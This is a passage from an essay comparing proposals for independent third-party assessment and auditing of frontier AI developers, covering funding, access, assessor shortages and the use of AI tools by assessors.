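Three published proposals would organise such reviews differently. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mostly describes what the Forum's members do or have considered. It lists three possible functions for outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In the robot cell, confirmation would mean recounting the network's misses or checking the reasoning in the safety case. Robustness would mean testing the detector with scenes and methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation would mean adding a specialist in, say, protective suits to the developer's team, though such a specialist is not really an independent assessor.

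*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which express how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

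IEC 61508 grades who the assessor works for. The AALs also grade how much the assessor has to rely on the developer's unverified claims, which the functional safety standards largely leave out. An FAA engineer working from the wrong figure for MCAS would have scored high on the first scale and low on the second.

The third proposal, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), would license independent verification organisations and stop the company from choosing its own assessor.

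| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer, which engages the assessor | Often the audited company today; they want other payment models explored urgently | Companies, through a compulsory pooled fund whose administrator picks and pays the assessor |
| Who gets access | Assessors the developer selects, at the times and depths it considers most useful | Auditors, to model internals, training processes, records and staff, in proportion to the assurance level | The licensed organisation, under a plan that an oversight body checks; an arbitrator settles disputes |
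| Who decides | The developer | The auditor decides what to conclude; the developer still decides on release unless a law or contract provides otherwise | Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, who treat the findings as evidence |

None of the three gives the assessor the power to block a release. Kalkar and colleagues come closest, because they want regulators to have the full findings and the authority to act on them. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Under that rule, heavy restrictions on what an assessor may see would count against the company's claim, but redactions made only for publication would not, as long as the assessor and the regulator had seen everything.

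Much of this structure does not exist yet, including the fund administrator and the body that would certify individual evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws passed so far in the United States. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. California will designate verification organisations but does not require anyone to use one, and Connecticut has a pilot for up to five such organisations.

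### Too few assessors and too little time

The most practical objection is that there are too few competent assessors. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues add that the existing pool overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors, who tend to have similar views about which risks matter. Stricter independence makes the shortage worse at first. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, which would temporarily exclude some of the best-qualified candidates.

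Part of the answer is to use outsiders only where the risk justifies them. IEC 61508, for example, accepts an independent colleague at SIL 1. Assessors can also specialise. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing organisations for particular kinds of work and letting several combine their expertise, with one accountable for the result. They also propose testing evaluators on simulated cases mixed into their normal work, much as a project can plant defects to test its reviewers. These tests would identify competent evaluators but would not produce many more by 2028.

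Outside assessments can be slow and expensive. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an exact repeat may be impossible if it depends on confidential technology. METR needed eleven weeks to study essentially one question at one company, while Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months. At that pace, assessors trying to fully assess every release would fall further behind with each one.

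Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when they no longer hold. These conditions are a kind of assumption of use. This scheme suits AI tools well because they can check daily whether a model version or setting has changed.

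Delay also has to be weighed against the consequences of a failure. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. But one disaster is not enough to establish that outside assessment is worthwhile for ordinary products, and for the robot cell, a few days of review by a competent colleague may be the better choice.

### Knowing less than the developer

Outsiders will nearly always know less about a system than the people who built it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which internal auditors may have a conflict of interest and external auditors may lack critical data. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessment should complement internal safety work, not replace it.

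That conclusion is sound, and independent assessment has never required the assessor to redo the developer's work. The developer has to make the case, and the assessor has to find where it fails. An assessor who can't train a neural network can still ask why nine consecutive misses should be independent. Kim and colleagues tried their own method, which includes interviews with people involved at each stage of a system's life, on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. They found problems specific to each system. The study covered only two systems and had no comparison group, so it is early evidence that outsiders can learn enough to be useful.

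The value of outside assessment depends heavily on the terms of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

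An agreement like this would have helped only partly with the Boeing 737 MAX. An outside assessor who heard about the ten-second reaction from a Boeing engineer could not have published it without Boeing's confirmation or a document. But the assessor could have asked for the simulator record and, if Boeing refused to confirm the account, reported that refusal.

### Who pays the assessor

An assessor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk.

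Some AI developers already have business ties to their outside evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

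The objection that developers pay their outside assessors also applies to much of functional safety, where manufacturers routinely pay the companies that certify their products. It is an objection to one way of funding independent assessment, and the main alternative is an internal assessor, whose whole salary comes from the developer. An outside firm with many clients can survive losing one. Accreditation is another safeguard, because certifiers that sell lenient verdicts risk losing their right to certify.

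The pooled fund goes further by preventing companies from choosing the assessors they pay for. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, a company could challenge an assessor for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The assessor would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Companies' contributions to the fund have to be compulsory for this to work. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through a trust that initially held $130 million, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

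Changing who pays assessors also leaves them dependent on developers in other ways. METR takes no fees but still relies on the companies for access, and the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for information. Of the three proposals, only the one with an arbitrator deals with both money and access.

### When the AI tool is better than the assessor

The last objection is specific to AI. If a tool finds more defects than any available assessor, rules that exclude it will leave defects in products, and people may die as a result. In the earlier example of 100 defective requirements, excluding the tool would leave about 24 more defects undetected.

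Assessors can use AI tools and still be independent of the developer. Of the arguments for independence, only accountability requires a human, and a person can be accountable for a verdict that relies heavily on a tool. The other arguments rule out tools under the developer's control. An outside body could therefore keep most of the benefit by running its own model, with its own instructions, on evidence it obtained directly. This would also ease the shortage of assessors, at least for work such as comparing every pair of requirements.

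AI tools might even let outside assessors learn more than they otherwise could. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For instance, a tool inside Anthropic's network could answer METR's questions about confidential data without revealing the data. METR would have to trust that nobody at Anthropic had altered the tool or limited what it could read, so the arrangement would need tamper-evident records and test questions with known answers.

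A human who has the final decision can still overrule a tool that is right, and if tools keep improving, this will account for a growing share of the mistakes. One way to limit this is to let the tool block approval but not grant it. Each serious problem it flagged would block approval until a named person closed the issue with a written reason. The drawback is the time spent on false alarms, and if there are too many, people will start closing issues without reading them.
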